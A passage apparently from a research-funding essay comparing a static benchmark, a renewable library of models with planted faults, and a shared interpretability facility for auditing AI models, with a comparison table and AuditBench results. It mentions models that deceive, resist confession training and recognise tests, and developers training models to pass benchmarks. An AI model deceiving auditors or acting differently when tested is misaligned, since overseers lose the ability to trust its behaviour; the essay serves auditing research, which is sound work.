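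| Condition | Static benchmark | Renewable library | Shared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Partly met: labels are reliable only if researchers know what the model knew | Met for planted faults, uncertain for natural ones | Not met: users must bring their own |
| Fixed target | Not met, and the data can't adapt | Not met, but staff can keep adding models | Not met, but staff can load newer models |
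| Sharing | Met: easy to publish | Met for open-weight models | Uncertain for closed models |
| Complementary inputs | Met: needs little computing power | Mostly met: large models need costly hardware | Partly met: supplies hardware, but users need training |
| Upkeep funding | Cheap to host, but hosting doesn't prevent ageing | Needs a long-term funder | Needs a long-term funder and regular new hardware |
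| Intended purpose | Doubtful: developers could train models to pass | Mostly met: designed for testing auditors | Uncertain: findings could also help build stronger models |
| Payoff lag | Months | Months for the first models | Perhaps a year or two to expand NDIF, longer for closed models |
| Closest precedent | ImageNet | CASP | A synchrotron |

The static benchmark most resembles ImageNet, because many teams would compete on the same labelled examples for years. Unlike ImageNet's photographs, though, answers from 2026 models may become poor examples, because later models may deceive in different ways. Developers could also train on the benchmark until their models avoided the kinds of deception it contained. The benchmark could still be worth funding if it was cheap and appeared quickly, particularly as one of several tests for automated researchers.

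The library would follow CASP's procedure, using new models with secret faults in each round. Making the models shouldn't be very difficult, since *AuditBench*'s automated process for generating the training examples is already public. The staff would need to vary the training methods. Unlike CASP's natural proteins, however, these faults would be artificial. Companies could help by contributing real faults that they had found but not yet announced, just as biologists give CASP their unpublished structures. Without some real cases, the library could end up measuring a skill that doesn't carry over to real systems.

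Like a synchrotron, the facility would let outside teams bring their own questions to an expensive central instrument. But biologists had good methods for interpreting X-ray data, and methods for interpreting activations are less reliable. On the easiest group of models in *AuditBench*, tools that examine internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The first auditing game suggests that the facility should let approved users search a model's training data, which may be more useful than its activations.

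As models get better at recognising tests, their behaviour becomes less reliable evidence, which strengthens the case for the facility. Researchers would still need known faults to learn which readings of a model's internals to trust, so a funder who wants the facility has a reason to pay for the library first.
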